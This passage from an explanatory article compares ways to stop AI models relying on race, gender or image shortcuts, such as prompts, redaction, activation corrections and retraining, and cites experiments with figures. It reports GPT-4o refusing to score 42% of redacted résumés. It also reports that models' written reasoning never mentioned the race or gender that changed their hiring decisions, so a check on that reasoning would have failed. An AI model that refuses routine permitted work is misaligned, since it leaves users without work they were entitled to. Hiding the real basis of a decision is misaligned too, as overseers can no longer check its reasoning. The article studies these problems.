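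Such instructions can look effective in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four of them on hiring decisions. With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates by race and gender stayed close to zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates, appeared when the prompts included a real company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The commercial models in that test are now several generations old, but the instruction in the Japanese study also failed on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

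Hoffstedde and colleagues then used a privacy filter to replace the names with a placeholder. The filter found every name, and the difference between women's and men's scores fell from 0.139 points to about 0.004. This drop was expected because the two versions of each résumé were now identical. Surprisingly, the models still gave these identical texts different scores in 17% of pairs, even with random sampling turned off. A gate that swapped the name, reran the model and flagged every change in the score would raise false alarms at about the same rate.

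The filter also led GPT-4o to refuse to score 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered the model's safety filter. Those refusals left the employer with no score, as a gate would have. Using the same ordinary name for every candidate might avoid this, but the researchers didn't test it.

In this experiment only the name revealed the candidate's gender, but real résumés contain other clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added cultural markers to 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, making 4,000 variants without names. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, markers such as hobbies and languages can bring the bias back. Karvonen and Marks added a line about belonging to a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favored candidates from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly white ones, although prestige may explain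 part of the difference.

Removing a feature from a text therefore requires the same list of cues as the rerun test, and both methods miss any cue left off the list. If the list is complete and the model doesn't need the cues, removing them is better than gating because it takes one run instead of two and requires no review.

### Correcting the model as it runs

A deployer with access to a model's activations can remove the feature there. One method, called ClArC (short for Class Artifact Compensation), starts with two sets of images, one with the feature and one without. It finds the direction $v$, scaled to length 1, in which the activations move when the feature appears, and the average activation $\bar{a}$ of the images without it. It then replaces each new activation $a$ with

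$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - \bar{a}),$$

which resets the amount of the feature to its average in clean images.

However, the direction may overlap with something useful. Suppose a classifier has two internal features, the first of which responds to the edge of a collapsed lung. The drain's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the clean average is zero. A film with a clear lung edge and no drain has the activation (2, 0). Its component along the drain's direction is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the correction subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.28, −0.96). This removes more than a third of the film's evidence of a collapse, even though the film shows no drain.

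*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the correction only when a condition holds. In its method, Reactive ClArC, the condition might be that a detector finds the feature, that the model predicts a class associated with it, or that an expert asks for the correction. The method is in effect a gate that repairs the output instead of withholding it.

They tested it on three skin-lesion image classifiers that had learned to use plasters, skin markings and light reflections as shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and on a test set with a reflection added to every image.

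| Classifier | Test images | No correction | Constant correction | Only for linked classes | Only if detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| ResNet18 | Reflection added | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 |
| VGG16 | Reflection added | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 |
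| EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection added | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 |

Constant correction lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points, and the conditional versions lowered it by at most 7. But no version came close to restoring normal accuracy on images with a reflection. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the condition sometimes fails to trigger, and that suppressing one direction may not remove all of the model's reliance on reflections. For these images, a gate that sent every image with a detected reflection to a dermatologist would probably have been safer than the correction.

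A related method weakens parts of the image itself. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for regions that matter both to a diagnostic model and to a separate model trained to recognize, for example, the patient's sex. They report that weakening these regions when the diagnostic model runs reduced disparities for the worst-served group. This could help when people can't see the cue and so wouldn't know what to paint out.

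Karvonen and Marks got better results with language models. They found directions for race and gender from short made-up scenarios, then shifted every activation to the midpoint between the two groups, at every token and in every layer. In four open-weight models, this brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also removed most of the bias from college affiliations, even though the scenarios signaled race in other ways. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

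However, a gap in interview rates is an average. If race changes 5% of decisions in favor of Black candidates and 4% against them, the gap is only 1 point, even though race changed 9% of decisions. The experiment therefore shows that the correction made the models fairer between groups, but not how many individual decisions still relied on race.

In the same study, a gate that checked written reasoning for mentions of race or gender would have failed. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of commercial models for such mentions in settings where the decisions were biased, and had GPT-4o review it as well, but found none. They then looked at 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Given this sample size, the true share of such decisions with a mention is probably below 5%. This fits Ferreira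 and colleagues' results on common-sense questions, where written reasoning was also a weak guide to what models relied on.

### Training the model not to rely on the feature

Training can go further than a run-time correction because the whole model can adapt. The simplest method is *rebalancing*, which shows the model more of the rare cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested it on chest X-rays selected so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. When this pattern was reversed in the test images, an ordinary classifier's AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing raised it to 0.84, and the best of the more elaborate methods reached 0.85.

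Rebalancing needs some films that break the pattern. If every training film with a pneumothorax shows a drain and no other film does, the labels give the model no reason to prefer the lung. Fel and colleagues designed a *reliance penalty* for this situation. It adds a second term to the error $R$ that training normally minimizes:

$$L = R + \lambda\, E\!\left[\nu^2\right].$$

Here $\nu$ measures how much the output score responds when the activation moves in the feature's direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two classifiers both have an error of 0.10 on the training films, but the first responds to the drain with $\nu = 2$ and the second doesn't respond to it at all. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the first totals 0.10 + 0.5 × 2² = 2.10 and the second totals 0.10, so training now favors the second.

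The method still needs examples to find the direction. In the main test, on pictures of birds, Fel and colleagues used 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. They recomputed the direction every 100 training steps, because the model otherwise learned to represent the background in a different direction that the penalty did not cover. In the 2,066 training pictures, the background always matched the type of bird. Ordinary training gave a *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst, of 51.6%. Applying the penalty to the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured the response.

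The result on chest X-rays was less impressive. Fel and colleagues used 1,152 training films, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when they trained the same classifier on balanced data. The penalty closed most of this gap when it used a direction based on drain labels, but so did simpler methods that erase the direction. Some versions matched or beat the balanced classifier when a language model picked out the suspicious internal features, including ones that responded to heart-monitor leads and text on the film.

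The language model did not need drain labels to choose those features. But the researchers had used drain status to balance the 600 films from which they found the direction, and they tuned the method on validation films with drain labels. The test had only 25 patients in each group, so differences of a few points mean little. Even the balanced classifier misclassified 44% of its worst group, so removing the shortcut does not guarantee that the model can diagnose the disease.

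Training against a detector can also weaken that detector.

### Models whose reasoning people can read

Another option is to use a model simple enough for people to check directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that this is better than adding explanations to a complex model. An explanation that matched the complex model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so the complex model would be unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and nobody knows which ones.

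Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists approximated it with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history, so the approximation could match its predictions while using different features. A gate based on such an approximation could wrongly block predictions for using race. Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can read those rules and see that they don't use race. Whether past crimes are an unacceptable proxy for race remains open, but people can debate this because the rules are visible.

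The main objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes than complex ones. Rudin calls this a myth when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions. Rudin concedes that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision, and that companies have little reason to sell a model anyone could copy.

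The argument is therefore strongest for a lender with a table of applicants' finances, who may not need a complex model, and weaker for X-rays and free text. Systems that predict from human-readable concepts, such as Joren and colleagues' lesion classifier, are a partial answer, but their concept detectors can still use shortcuts.

### Where rejection keeps an advantage

A company that rents a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it or edit its activations. Hoffstedde and colleagues note that instructions and redaction are among the few remedies left. The rerun test also works on a rented model, and it can test a feature that the company doesn't want to delete. For example, a college affiliation may reveal race but also say something about a candidate's education. The company can keep the college in the résumé, then rerun the model with a comparable college and see whether the decision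 changes.

If the model returns a numerical score, though, the employer could use the average of the two versions' scores instead of rejecting the output. The average doesn't depend on which of the two colleges the candidate attended. Rejection is more useful when outputs don't average well, as with written assessments, or when the edit is good enough to raise doubts about an answer but not to supply a new one. In the chest film example, the 0.34 depends on how the edit filled in the area under the drain, so it may justify calling a radiologist but would be a poor basis for a report.

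Developers can't remove a feature from all of a model's inputs if the model is allowed to use it in some cases, such as using sex to set a dose of zolpidem but not to assess a loan. Corrections can also apply only in some cases. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of stripes, which are a valid sign of a zebra but misleading in a picture of a horse jumping a striped hurdle. Fel and colleagues trained a dog classifier to rely on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears otherwise.

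Rejecting the output and removing the feature both require the system to recognize what kind of decision it is making, but mistakes have different consequences. If the system mistakes a dosing question for a lending question and removes the patient's sex, a woman may get the wrong dose without anyone noticing. If it makes the same mistake but rejects the output instead, a pharmacist sees the case. Rejection is safer when the system often misidentifies the decision and a competent person is available to review rejected cases.

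*A rare shortcut found after release.* Suppose the hospital finds that its classifier uses the mark of a portable scanner. Retraining takes time and suitable films, and Bareeva and colleagues cite work in which retraining made reliance on other, unlabeled shortcuts worse. The hospital can start withholding reports as soon as it has a detector for the mark. If 20 of 1,000 films a day carry the mark and 5 of those reports rely on it, withholding all 20 catches those 5 but also holds back 15 sound reports, a false-positive rate of 1.5%. (This ignores reports that rely on the mark's absence.) Checking only for the mark's presence is enough here because the mark is rare. Chest drains are more common, so the same rule for them would withhold far more reports.

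*Reliance left over after repair.* Müller and Berens could still predict the patient's sex with 67% accuracy (chance is 50%) from the features their rebalanced classifier used for its diagnosis. This shows that the features still contained information about sex, but not that the classifier relied on it. The partial recovery in the reflection test is better evidence that a repaired model can still rely on a shortcut. A gate could catch some of the outputs that still do.

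However, a successful repair makes a gate harder to justify. Suppose the lender's repair cuts the share of tainted decisions from 1% to 0.2%, or 20 of its 10,000 daily decisions. At the loose threshold, the gate would flag 14 of them along with 499 sound decisions, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. At the strict threshold, about 7% would be right. Both percentages are below the 10.8% that the lender needs to break even. The rerun test is an exception if the disallowed feature has its own field and the model always gives the same answer to the same application. Under those conditions, the test raises no false alarms, however rare tainted decisions become.
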